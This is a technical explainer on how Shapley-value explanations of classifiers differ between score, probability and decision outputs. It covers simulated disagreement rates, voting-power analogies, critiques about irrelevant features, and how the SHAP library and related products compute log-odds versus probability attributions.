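This account fits the reweighting formula, since an unusually low value of feature 1 would lower the probability more than an unusually high one would raise it. It is easier to apply when the stand-in values come from a distribution, because only its mean and standard deviation matter.

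The benefit of removing uncertainty about feature 1 depends on feature 2. If x₁ stays at −0.1, its Shapley value for the probability is −0.034 when x₂ is 0, +0.064 when x₂ is 2, and −0.008 when x₂ is 5. The last case would be extremely rare, since 5 is five standard deviations from the mean. The probability is then high for almost any value of x₁, so there is little uncertainty left to remove. Kumar and Chandran make the general point that increasing one feature can raise or lower the other's Shapley value for the probability.

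### Which cases have sign disagreements

With x₂ fixed at 2, feature 1's Shapley value for the score is negative whenever x₁ is below 0. Its Shapley value for the probability is negative only when x₁ is below about −0.45, and its Shapley value for the decision only when x₁ is below about −0.41. When x₁ is between about −0.41 and 0, feature 1 therefore has a negative Shapley value for the score but positive ones for the probability and the decision. When x₁ is between about −0.45 and −0.41, only its Shapley value for the probability is positive.

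When the mean score is 0, a feature's Shapley value can change sign between the score and another output only if the feature moves the score away from the final result. For example, a feature that slightly lowers the score can get a positive value for another output in a case that ends up above the cutoff, and the reverse can happen below it. The other feature keeps its sign for all three outputs. If both features move the score in the same direction, neither changes sign.

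A positive mean score adds another kind of disagreement. For a case that is exactly average on both features, with β₀ = 1 and the same standard deviations, both Shapley values for the score are 0. In the probit model, the values for the probability are +0.135 and +0.048, and those for the decision are +0.239 and +0.089. These positive values come entirely from the loss of uncertainty. The expected score was already above the cutoff, so learning that both features are average makes a positive outcome more likely.

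Because these Shapley values are strictly positive, they stay positive when a feature is slightly below its mean, where its Shapley value for the score is negative. If feature 2 is at its mean, feature 1's Shapley value for the probability stays positive until feature 1 falls to about −0.50, a quarter of a standard deviation below its mean. Its Shapley value for the decision stays positive until feature 1 falls to −1, where the case reaches the cutoff.

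### Why the more variable feature gains importance

Suppose both features equal 1 and β₀ is 0. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 1 for the score. In the probit model with feature standard deviations of 2 and 1, the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are 0.282 and 0.195 for the probability, and 0.325 and 0.175 for the decision.

Kumar and Chandran explain the difference with a bank that accepts applicants whose score is at least 0. Both of an applicant's features equal 0.1. Feature 1 varies a great deal, while feature 2 rarely changes the score by more than 0.1. If the bank knows only feature 1, it can be almost certain that the applicant will be accepted, since feature 2 is unlikely to bring the score below 0. If it knows only feature 2, the decision is still very uncertain. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, for example, the chance of acceptance is 98% in the first case and 52%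 in the second. The Shapley values for the decision are then 0.479 for feature 1 and 0.021 for feature 2, even though each feature adds 0.1 to the score.

Because the advantage of the more variable feature is strict, it can have a slightly smaller effect on the score than the other feature and still be more important for the probability or the decision. The exact boundary is easy to find. With two features, the difference between their Shapley values is the expected output when only feature 1 is known minus the expected output when only feature 2 is known. Setting this to zero gives a straight line for each output:

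- **Score:** x₂ = x₁
- **Probability:** β₀ + x₂ = (β₀ + x₁) × √((λ + σ₁²)/(λ + σ₂²))
- **Decision:** β₀ + x₂ = (β₀ + x₁) × σ₁/σ₂

With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the slopes are 1 for the score, 1.36 for the logit probability, 1.58 for the probit probability and 2 for the decision. So when β₀ is 0 and both features are positive, feature 2 is more important for the decision only when it is more than twice as large as feature 1.

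Two features with Shapley values of opposite sign are equally important when the values add up to zero. By efficiency, this happens when the output equals its base value. If β₀ is 0, this boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0 for all three outputs, so they don't disagree on the ranking. If β₀ is 1, x₁ + x₂ is 0 on the boundary for the score, −0.42 for the logit probability and −1 for the decision. A case with x₁ = −0.7 and x₂ = 0.5 falls between the first two boundaries. Feature 1 is more important for the score, but feature 2 is more important for the probability, with a Shapley value of +0.104 against −0.054 for feature 1.

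### The simulated percentages

Kumar and Chandran drew a million cases for each combination of mean score and standard deviations, using the logit version of the formulas. These are the percentages of cases with a sign disagreement:

| Mean score | Standard deviations | Score and probability | Probability and decision | Score and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
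| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |
| 1 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.23% | – | – |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 16.81% | 23.94% |
| 1 | 200 and 100 | 21.33% | 0.30% | 21.63% |

And these are the percentages in which the most important feature differs:

| Mean score | Standard deviations | Score and probability | Probability and decision | Score and decision |
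|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 6.94% | 6.95% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 3.53% | 3.42% | 6.95% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 6.95% | 0.00% | 6.95% |
| 1 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.11% | – | – |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 5.53% | 5.24% | 10.77% |
| 1 | 200 and 100 | 6.94% | 0.00% | 6.94% |

(The dashes mark a setting in which practically every case passes the cutoff. The decision never varies, so all its Shapley values are zero.)

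When the scores vary very little, the S-shaped curve is nearly straight over their range, so the probability behaves like the score. When they vary enormously, almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the probability behaves like the decision. The score and the decision still disagree at both extremes. When the mean score is 0, their disagreement doesn't change at all, because multiplying both features by the same number leaves every expected decision as it was. Low variance therefore makes it safe to use a score explanation in place of a probability explanation, but not in place of a decision explanation.

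Each case has two features, and either can change sign. Kumar and Chandran describe the sign percentages only as the percentage of the sample with a disagreement, but calculating the 21.63% from their formulas shows that they count cases in which at least one feature's sign disagrees. Feature 1 changes sign in about 9.9% of cases and feature 2 in about 11.8%, never both at once. At a mean score of 0, the chance that a given feature's sign disagrees is therefore half the printed percentage on average, or about 11% for the score and the decision and 3% for the score and the probability. At a mean score of 1, it is somewhat more than half, because both features can change sign in a case slightly below average on both.

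The three sign percentages in the middle row for a mean score of 0 also imply how often each output differs in sign from the other two: the decision in about 16.3% of cases, the score in 5.3% and the probability in 1.2%. Most of the sign disagreement in this setting therefore comes from applying the cutoff, and relatively little from the S-shaped curve.

For feature rankings, the probability's boundary always lies between those for the score and the decision, so its rates of disagreement with the two, 3.53% and 3.42%, add up to the 6.95% rate between the score and the decision. When the mean score is 0, these rates can also be calculated from the angles between the boundaries. After dividing each feature by its standard deviation, the cases are spread evenly in all directions, so the share of cases between two boundary lines is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The angle for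 the score and the decision is 12.5 degrees, which gives about 7%.

By the same calculation, the ranking disagreement at a mean score of 0 depends on the ratio of the two features' standard deviations. It is zero when the standard deviations are equal and peaks at 7.1% when one is about 2.3 times the other, so the ratio of 2 in the simulations is close to the worst case.

Kumar and Chandran write that disagreement grows with the mean score, except when the variance is very high. That holds for most of their figures, but the sign disagreement between the probability and the decision falls slightly, from 17.51% to 16.81%. They point out that real data often have one class with a probability above 0.95. In a logit model, that corresponds to a score above about 3, but their simulations stop at a mean score of 1.

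### Importance over the whole sample

Analysts often measure a feature's "global" importance by summing its absolute Shapley values over all cases. For the score, this sum is proportional to the feature's standard deviation, so the ratio of feature 1's importance to feature 2's is σ₁/σ₂. For the other two outputs, the more variable feature's relative importance is even greater. The table gives the ratio of feature 1's importance to feature 2's for a mean score of 0.

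| Standard deviations | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 200 and 100 | 2.00 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.26 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |
| 500 and 100 | 5.00 | 6.28 | 6.26 |

A mean score of 1 changes these ratios very little. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, for instance, they become 5.00, 6.39 and 6.23.

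For standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratio for the probability is 28% higher than for the score, and it is also higher than for the decision. So the probability's result doesn't always fall between the other two, although it does for the ranking within a single case. The difference looks smaller as a share of the total, where feature 1 goes from 83% for the score to 87% for the probability. Feature 1 comes first in every row, so in these simulations the outputs disagree only about how much more important it is overall than feature 2.

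### From the simulation to real data

The percentages come from a simple setting with two independent normal features and an additive score, and those for the logit model also rely on an approximation to the logistic curve. The approximation is probably the least important of these simplifications. The number of features matters more because a model with twenty features gives each case twenty chances of a sign disagreement. The share of cases with at least one could therefore be much higher, even if each feature changed sign less often.

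The normal distribution, however, probably makes sign disagreements more common than in many real models, because a normal feature always has reference values on both sides of the case's value. A yes-or-no feature, such as owning a home, has them on one side at most, so the sign of its Shapley value is fixed when the score is additive. Interactions between features would remove this guarantee, but the simulations include none.

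Nobody seems to have repeated the counts on real data. The closest published check on a trained model is an appendix figure in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), a preprint by Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. The figure compares one model's features by their Shapley values over many cases, and the order of the important features differs between the log-odds and the probability. This change in overall order never occurred in Kumar and Chandran's table. But the figure doesn't include a count of disagreements, and the researchers obtained the probability values by rescaling the log-odds values instead of calculating them directly. In the journal version, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) describe their general method for such rescaling as approximate and biased relative to the true Shapley values, so some of the difference in order could come from the rescaling.

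*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gave an even earlier, made-up example of a disagreement between a prediction and a decision. Its model has three features and a cutoff of 1, and the prediction is 22. SHAP gives the third feature the largest weight for the prediction. But that feature affects the prediction only when at least one of the other two is present, and the prediction has then already reached the cutoff, so the feature has no effect on the decision.

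Some applied researchers assume that a feature's Shapley value has the same sign for the probability as for the log-odds. *Improving sport horse selection using machine learning* uses gradient-boosted decision trees to predict which horses will become elite show jumpers, and explains the model's log-odds. The researchers correctly warn that the size of a Shapley value is in log-odds, not probability, but they reason that a positive value still means the feature increases the predicted probability, because the logistic curve always rises. With many reference cases that inference can fail, as it did in 6.45% of Kumar and Chandran's cases in the middle setting, and tree models usually add interactions as well. The only way to find out how often it fails for the horse model is to calculate the Shapley values for the probability too.

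## Explaining the decision itself

Dividing a yes-or-no decision among features is closely related to the political problem of measuring how much power each member of a committee has. In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to committees in which each member has a number of votes and a motion passes when the votes in favor reach a quota. A group of members is worth 1 if it can pass a motion by itself and 0 otherwise. If the members join one at a time, exactly one of them, called the pivotal member, brings the total up to the quota. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

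Suppose three members have 4, 3 and 2 votes and the quota is 5. No member can pass a motion alone, but any two can, so the second member to join is always pivotal. Each member is equally likely to join second, so each has an index of 1/3, and the member with 4 votes has no more power than the member with 2.

Now suppose the members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and the quota is 51. The member with 49 votes is pivotal only in the order 50, 49, 1, and the member with 1 vote only in the order 50, 1, 49. The member with 50 votes is pivotal in the other four orders, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The member with 49 votes has the same power as the member with 1, because each can pass a motion with the largest member and neither can pass one without that member.

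Suppose a classifier accepts applicants who score at least 51 points above a single reference, and three features raise one applicant's score by 50, 49 and 1 points relative to that reference. The features' Shapley values are 50, 49 and 1 for the score, but 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the decision. A feature's contribution to the score and its power over the decision are different quantities, so they need not be proportional.

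Most classifiers differ from a committee in two ways. Features can lower the score as well as raise it, whereas committee members can only add votes. There are also usually many reference cases, so each Shapley value is an average of the values computed against each case. An accepted applicant's values add up to 1 against a reference case that the model rejects, and to 0 against one that it accepts.

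### An applicant just below the cutoff

An example in Kumar and Chandran's two-feature probit model shows how a feature can help with the score and count against the applicant in the decision. The mean score is 0, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and the cutoff is 0. The applicant has a value of 0.5 for feature 1 and −0.6 for feature 2. The score is −0.1, so the lender narrowly rejects the application. The closed-form formulas give these results:

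| | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Feature 1 known | 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.691 |
| Feature 2 known | −0.6 | 0.394 | 0.382 |
| Both known | −0.1 | 0.460 | 0 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | +0.5 | +0.102 | −0.095 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | −0.6 | −0.142 | −0.405 |

If feature 1 enters first, it raises the expected decision by 0.191, because an above-average value makes acceptance more likely. If it enters second, it lowers the expected decision from 0.382 to 0. The lender accepts the 38% of applicants with a second value of −0.6 whose first value is at least 0.6, and this applicant's first value is only 0.5. Averaging +0.191 and −0.382 gives feature 1 a Shapley value of −0.095. Adding feature 1 second raises the expected probability, from 0.394 to 0.460, because the probability does not drop abruptly when an applicant narrowly misses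 the cutoff.

The negative value means only that 0.5 led to fewer acceptances, averaged over the two orders, than the values that could have replaced it. It doesn't mean that the applicant would have done better with a lower first value. At −1, feature 1's Shapley value for the decision would also be negative, at −0.362.

A feature can also keep its positive sign in a rejection. If feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is −2, the lender again rejects the application, but it accepts only 16% of applicants with that value of feature 2. Learning feature 1 second now lowers the acceptance probability by 0.159, while learning it first raises it by 0.341, so its Shapley value is +0.091. Feature 1 gets less of the blame because the lender would reject most applicants with that value of feature 2 anyway.

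### The jump at the cutoff

Suppose the first applicant's value for feature 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The score reaches 0, and the lender accepts.

| Value of feature 1 | 0.5 | Just under 0.6 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Feature 1, value for the probability | +0.102 | +0.135 | +0.135 |
| Feature 2, value for the probability | −0.142 | −0.135 | −0.135 |
| Feature 1, value for the decision | −0.095 | −0.078 | +0.422 |
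| Feature 2, value for the decision | −0.405 | −0.422 | +0.078 |

At the cutoff, both Shapley values for the decision rise by exactly 0.5 and change sign. Feature 2 goes from the main reason for a rejection to a minor reason for an acceptance, although its value hasn't changed. Kumar and Chandran point out this discontinuity and warn that two applicants with nearly identical features can get very different explanations if they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

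The size of the jump follows from the general formula. When the applicant crosses the cutoff, v changes abruptly from 0 to 1 for the full set of features. For every smaller set, v is an average over many possible stand-ins, and a tiny change in the applicant barely affects it. The full set appears once in the formula for each feature, when that feature is the last to enter. With n features, the weight of that term is

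(n − 1)! × 0! / n! = 1/n

So each feature's value rises by 1/n, and the n jumps add up to the change of 1 in the decision.

If there are n features, any whose Shapley value is between −1/n and 0 just below the cutoff becomes positive just above it. With ten features, all those between −0.1 and 0 change sign at once. The average Shapley value always changes sign, because the values add up to −b just below the cutoff and 1 − b just above it, where b is the share of reference cases the model accepts (strictly between 0 and 1). With ten features and an acceptance rate of 70%, the average goes from −0.07 to +0.03.

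Every value rises by the same amount, so the features keep their signed order, but their order of importance can still reverse. In the table, the more important feature changes from feature 2 just below the cutoff to feature 1 at the cutoff.

(The jump is exactly 1/n only if the applicant has no value in common with any reference case, which is normal for continuous features but not for yes-or-no ones. Against a reference that differs from the applicant in k features, those k features jump by 1/k each and the others don't jump at all.)

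### Moving the cutoff

A lender can also change the decision by moving the cutoff, without changing the model. The next table shows how this affects the Shapley values for the bank's applicant, whose probability of repayment stays at 0.73. The reference cases are still the two earlier borrowers.

| Cutoff | Decision | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | Accept | +0.25 | −0.25 |
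| 0.50 | Accept | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Reject | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.90 | Reject | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.985 | Reject | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.995 | Reject | 0 | 0 |

The missed payment accounts for the whole rejection at the original cutoff of 0.75, but income does at 0.90. The Shapley values for the score are −0.5 and −0.6 at both cutoffs, since the cutoff isn't used to calculate them.

In the first and last rows, every Shapley value is zero. At a cutoff of 0.995, the bank would reject the applicant, both earlier borrowers and every mixture of their features, so v(S) is 0 for every set S and no feature adds anything. The zeros are correct, but they don't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected them. If the reference cases include a borrower the bank would accept, a rejected applicant's values must add up to a negative number, so at least one feature gets a non-zero value.

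The table also helps explain why the score and the probability disagree. A probability of 0.73 passes every cutoff up to 0.73 and fails every higher one. If the cutoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability is therefore the share of cutoffs that the applicant passes, which is the average decision. By the linearity axiom, the Shapley values for the probability are the averages of the Shapley values for the decision over all those cutoffs. By the same argument, the Shapley values for the score are the totals of those for the decision over cutoffs spread evenly in log-odds.

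Income's Shapley value for the decision is positive at cutoffs between 0.27 and 0.73 and negative between 0.83 and 0.99. On the probability scale, the positive range is almost three times as long as the negative one, and the weighted average is +0.12. In log-odds, the positive range runs from −1 to 1 and the negative one from 1.6 to 4.6, so the negative range is longer, and the total is −0.5. Both results combine the same decision explanations but weight the high cutoffs differently.

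### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and co-authors have a more basic objection to Shapley values for classifiers. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argued that Shapley values, even when calculated exactly, can give more importance to features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones.

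*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses logic to define which features are relevant to a decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is also never needed to change the decision, because if changing it along with other features can change the decision, changing only the others can too.

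*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. In the explained case, all four features are 1, so the output is 0. Feature 4 is irrelevant here because the output is 0 whenever the first three features are all 1. Yet if every combination of values is equally likely, feature 4 has a Shapley value of +0.17 and the other three have −0.12 each, so the irrelevant feature ranks first.

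Feature 4 gets its value from the sets in which at least one of the first three features is unknown. When nothing else is known, learning that feature 4 is 1 doubles the expected output, from 0.19 to 0.38, because the output can be 1 only when feature 4 is 1. Once the first three features are known, learning feature 4 doesn't change the expected output. The Shapley value averages feature 4's effect over all the sets, including those where the effect depends on what the model does in other cases. Feature 4 still gets a nonzero value if a single reference of four zeros replaces the equally likely combinations. Its value is then +0.25, and the others get −0.08 each.

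The opposite failure occurs in another of their models, where the value of feature 3 determines which of the other two features sets the output. When all three features are 1, feature 3 has a Shapley value of zero, even though fixing features 2 and 3 is one of the two minimal ways to guarantee the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no function in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. Their lower bound on the number of functions that give an irrelevant feature a non-zero value is roughly the square root of the number of all functions, or about 250 out of 65,536 for four features. They call their bounds loose, so the true share could be much larger, but we couldn't infer much about the functions that lenders or hospitals train from a count of all possible functions.

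These examples contradict a common reading of Shapley values, in which the top-ranked feature is the one that determined the model's decision in a given case. They are consistent with Shapley's axioms. The null player axiom doesn't apply to feature 4, because adding it changes the value of several sets.

### Replacing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's formula but blame the value function and propose several new ones. One of them replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the output for the explained case and 0 if it doesn't, then averages as before. They tested this on six small decision trees with more than two classes. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times in 112 cases, and the modified version never did.

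But ordinary Shapley values for several classes depend on the numbers that stand for the classes, so removing those numbers may have been enough to fix the six trees. With a yes-or-no output, using "same output" changes nothing if the case's output is 1, because "same output" is then just the decision. If the output is 0, every Shapley value changes sign but keeps its size. In the four-feature example, the irrelevant feature still ranks first, with −0.17 against +0.12. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the matching rule can't rule out the problem for yes-or-no classifiers.

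Their stricter proposal sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values in each explanation are then the Shapley–Shubik index of a voting game in which a group of features wins if it guarantees the decision. Relevant features always get a positive value and irrelevant ones get zero. In the four-feature example, the first three features now get 1/3 each and the fourth gets zero.

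For some models, using the strict value function amounts to choosing a different reference. Suppose the model's output never falls when a feature rises, and every feature has a lowest possible value. Then a set of an accepted applicant's features guarantees acceptance exactly when the applicant would still be accepted with every other feature at its lowest value. The strict value function is therefore the ordinary value function for the decision, with a single reference applicant whose features are all at their lowest values.

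Worst-case guarantees can also be uninformative. In Kumar and Chandran's model, the features have no upper or lower limit, so an extreme value of one can always reverse the decision, whatever the value of the other. Only fixing both features guarantees the decision, so each gets an attribution of 1/2 for every applicant, whether the lender accepts or rejects and whatever the features' values or variances. The applicant just below the cutoff would learn nothing from this about which feature mattered more.

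The strict version's values are all positive or zero, so they can't disagree in sign, but they also don't show applicants which features helped and which hurt. The strict version should also remove the disagreement between the score and the probability, since two inputs with the same score always have the same probability. But when the score is continuous, almost no other input matches exactly, so Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance for numerical outputs. The choice of units then matters again, because a tolerance of 0.5 in log-odds doesn't match the same inputs as a tolerance of 0.05 in probability.

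The calculation is also harder. Létoffé and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the values from random orders of the features. For complex models, it tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0.0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is fair for the digits but not for the irises. A low score shows only that the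 two tools rank features differently, as one would expect from two different value functions.

### Replies to the critique

There seems to be no published rebuttal from other researchers, so the objections appear mainly in the critics' own papers. (The NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and its authors encourage people to read the public reviews.)

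One objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different kinds of importance, so a mismatch between them isn't a fault in either. Huang and Marques-Silva answer in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that, for a single classifier, a feature of "paramount importance" can have a Shapley value of zero while one that serves no purpose has the largest value. But this answer assumes that importance means relevance, which the objection disputes.

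Their better argument concerns what advocates of Shapley values have promised. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who helped introduce Shapley values for explaining models, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Someone who reads that sentence without the formula would expect feature 4 to get 0. The objection therefore does defend Shapley values as a measure of average effects, but accepting it means giving up the simpler description, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets 0.

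Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigor, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of work that relied on SHAP. That request is more reasonable for studies whose only evidence is a ranking, but it goes too far for studies that used SHAP only to find promising variables and then tested them in some other way. Marques-Silva still called rigorous explainability with SHAP a myth in a July 2026 invited talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

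Research on databases gives the critics some independent support. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how to divide responsibility for the answer to a true-or-false query among the facts in a database. The usual method gives a set of facts the value 1 if the query holds in it and 0 otherwise. They argue that Shapley's axioms don't require this method. Only two of the four axioms translate into clearly desirable properties for queries, and one becomes meaningless. The resulting scores can also be hard to interpret, because seemingly unrelated facts can affect how two facts compare.

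Their alternative is to find the minimal sets of facts that make the query true and give each fact credit for every such set that contains it, in an amount that depends on the set's size. In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the minimal winning groups are 50 with 49 and 50 with 1. The largest member belongs to both groups and the others to one each, so the credits are in the ratio 2:1:1, whereas the Shapley–Shubik indices are in the ratio 4:1:1. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that each measure of this kind is itself the Shapley value of some game, and they suggest adapting the approach to classifiers, though this would take more computation. Their objection to scoring sets as 1 or 0 also applies to the strict value function of Létoffé and colleagues.

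## How software computes score and probability explanations

A bank that asks for an explanation in log-odds can get two different answers, depending on when the software converts to log-odds. The software can average the log-odds over the reference cases, as in all the score explanations so far, or it can average the probabilities and then convert each average to log-odds. In the earlier example with equally likely log-odds of 0 and 4, the first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.05.

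The choice changes the explanation for the bank's applicant:

| Calculation | Nothing known | Income known | Missed payment known | Both known | Income's Shapley value | Missed payment's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | 2.10 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Log-odds of the average probability | 0.83 | 1.60 | 0.51 | 1.00 | +0.63 | −0.46 |
| Average probability | 0.696 | 0.832 | 0.625 | 0.731 | +0.121 | −0.086 |

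The first two rows are both in log-odds and both end at the applicant's score of 1, so a chart labeled "log-odds" could show either. But income counts against the applicant in the first row and in the applicant's favor in the second, and the most important feature also changes.

The second row agrees with the probability on signs and ranking in this example, but not always. With a single reference there is nothing to average, so the two log-odds calculations are identical, and both can disagree with the probability. In the hypothetical lender's model with an interaction between income and mortgages, both would give the mortgage a Shapley value of +1, while its Shapley value for the probability is −0.107.

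### When the log-odds of an average measure evidence

The second calculation has a statistical meaning that the first lacks. The weight of evidence of a piece of information is how much it changes the log-odds of an outcome. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, applicants who are alike in every other respect have a 10% chance of default, and learning about one applicant's credit-card and other revolving debt raises that applicant's chance to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence is log(2.25) = 0.81.

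Agus Sudjianto and Denis Burakov, who wrote that paper in October 2026, prove in its Proposition 2 when Shapley values divide up this evidence. The value function is

v(S) = log-odds of the average probability among cases that share the known features S

If the model's probabilities are the true ones, v(S) minus the base value equals the evidence supplied by the features in S. Each feature's Shapley value is then the evidence it adds, averaged over all orders in which the features could be learned.

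The average true probability of default among applicants who share some features is that group's default rate, so its log-odds are the correct log-odds for someone who knows only those features. Averaging the individual log-odds does not give this value. In the example with log-odds of 0 and 4, the outcome happens in 74% of cases, so the correct log-odds are 1.05, but the average of the individual log-odds is 2.

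The proposition needs three things: true probabilities, stand-in values drawn from cases that share the known features, and averaging of probabilities. These conditions are sufficient, though the evidence and the Shapley values could also coincide in other cases. Software that draws stand-ins independently fails the second condition unless the features are independent. (For explaining a refusal, Sudjianto and Burakov average log-odds instead, over applicants who narrowly passed.)

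### What SHAP explains by default

The explainers in the SHAP library explain different outputs by default. TreeExplainer, which handles ensembles of decision trees, has a model_output setting that defaults to "raw", the number the trees produce. According to SHAP's documentation, this is the log-odds for a two-class gradient-boosted model from XGBoost or LightGBM, but the probability for a random forest from scikit-learn. An analyst who runs the same explanation code on a boosted model and a random forest will therefore compare a score explanation with a probability explanation. Some of the difference between the two feature rankings could come from the change of output.

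Setting model_output to "probability" requires a background dataset, which supplies the reference cases, and requires the stand-in values to be drawn independently. Without a background dataset, TreeExplainer uses figures stored in the trees during training and can explain only the raw output.

SHAP's documentation describes those stored figures as the number of training examples that went down each path. That is right for some models, but Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a guide from a company whose software builds on SHAP, points out that for other training objectives each example is weighted by the second derivative of the loss. For the usual logistic objective this is p(1 − p), where p is the example's predicted probability at that stage of training. An example at 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.99. A score explanation that uses these weights measures departures from a weighted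 average of the training data, in which confidently classified examples hardly count.

KernelExplainer works with any model, since the user supplies the function to explain. Its default link option, "identity", leaves the averaged outputs unchanged, so a function that returns probabilities gets a probability explanation and one that returns log-odds gets a score explanation. With "logit", SHAP averages the probabilities and then converts the averages to log-odds, as in the second row of the table. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* presents "logit" as an option for classifiers that output probabilities. An analyst who uses it expecting the same result as TreeExplainer's default would get +0.63 for the applicant's income instead of −0.5.

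Commercial products can switch between score and probability explanations without the user asking. According to the *SHAP reference* for DataRobot, a machine-learning platform, Shapley values from its permutation explainer are in the units of the prediction, while those from TreeExplainer are in log-odds for most two-class models. The platform selects the explainer, and it uses the permutation explainer for any pipeline with a step that the specialized explainers don't support. Adding such a step could change which output is explained, even if it barely affected the predictions.

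DataRobot also gives a formula for checking values in log-odds. The values should add up to the log-odds of the prediction minus the log-odds of the average prediction. This would be right for KernelExplainer with the logit link, but not for TreeExplainer, whose base value is an average of log-odds. For the bank's applicant, the formula gives a total of +0.17, but the Shapley values for the score add up to −1.1.

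### Probability values from TreeExplainer

When the trees produce log-odds, TreeExplainer computes probability values by rescaling the Shapley values of that score separately for each reference case. The results are generally not exact Shapley values of the probability.

The reason is speed. As Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, explain, the efficient algorithm avoids the usual exponential cost only because the model is an ensemble of decision trees. The score is a sum over trees, so by the linearity axiom the algorithm can explain each tree separately and add the results. The probability is an S-shaped function of the whole sum, and no such division into trees is available. (A random forest's probability is an average over its trees, so its values don't need rescaling.)

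The rescaling works as follows. For each reference case r, the software calculates the Shapley values of the score. It multiplies all of them by

(probability of the explained case − probability of r) / (score of the explained case − score of r)

and then averages the results over the reference cases. Chen, Lundberg and Lee call this the generalized rescale rule in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, and they note that the same rule makes possible TreeExplainer's explanations of a model's loss. Their proof that it gives exact Shapley values covers only a series of linear models. In an earlier paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, wrote that passing the nonlinear part back in this way is "clearly an approximation".

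The library's documentation makes this easy to miss. It describes Tree SHAP as "fast and exact" and states that the values for the probability sum to the model's probability. With the base value included, they do, but the rescaling guarantees that sum even when the individual values are wrong. The library automatically checks the sum only for the raw output, and the same check on the probability couldn't detect errors in the individual values.

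For the bank's applicant, the approximation is close to the exact values. The factors are 0.072 for the borrower who earns 70,000 and 0.236 for the one who earns 20,000. Income gets ½ × (−3 × 0.072 + 2 × 0.236) = +0.128, against an exact value of +0.121, and the missed payment gets −0.092, against −0.086. The rule reproduces the sign disagreement because it gives different weights to comparisons with different borrowers.

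Within one comparison, however, every feature gets the same positive factor, so the rescaled values have the same signs and ranking as the score's Shapley values. They therefore can't show a disagreement between score and probability that arises against a single reference. In the mortgage example, the score rises from 0 to 7 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.999, which makes the factor 0.071. The mortgage's rescaled value is +0.071. A lender using TreeExplainer would tell this applicant that the mortgage raised the probability of repayment, although its exact Shapley value for the probability is −0.107.

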